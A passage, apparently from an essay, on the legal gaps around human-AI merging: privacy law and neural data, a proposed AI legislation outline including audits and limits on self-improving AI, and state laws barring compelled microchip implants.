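Privacy laws control what a company does with neural recordings, but most of the disputed questions about merging are about other things. Someone who lets a chatbot make their decisions may never produce any neural data. A privacy law can stop an implant's maker from selling a user's recordings, but it doesn't generally require the maker to keep supporting the device, or protect a patient who wants to keep an implant after the maker goes bankrupt. A copied mind would also have no clear legal standing.

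Amodei's outline for legislation to pace AI includes risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on self-improving AI. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz quotes these passages with approval. These rules would help determine how much time people have before they face superhuman AI, but they would not cover how employers treat workers who refuse implants.

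Wisconsin passed a law in 2006 that forbids anyone to require another person to have a microchip implanted, and several other American states later passed similar laws. The legislators were thinking of identification tags, but the principle could extend to brain implants. Even then, such a law wouldn't help Ben, because nobody required him to have an implant.
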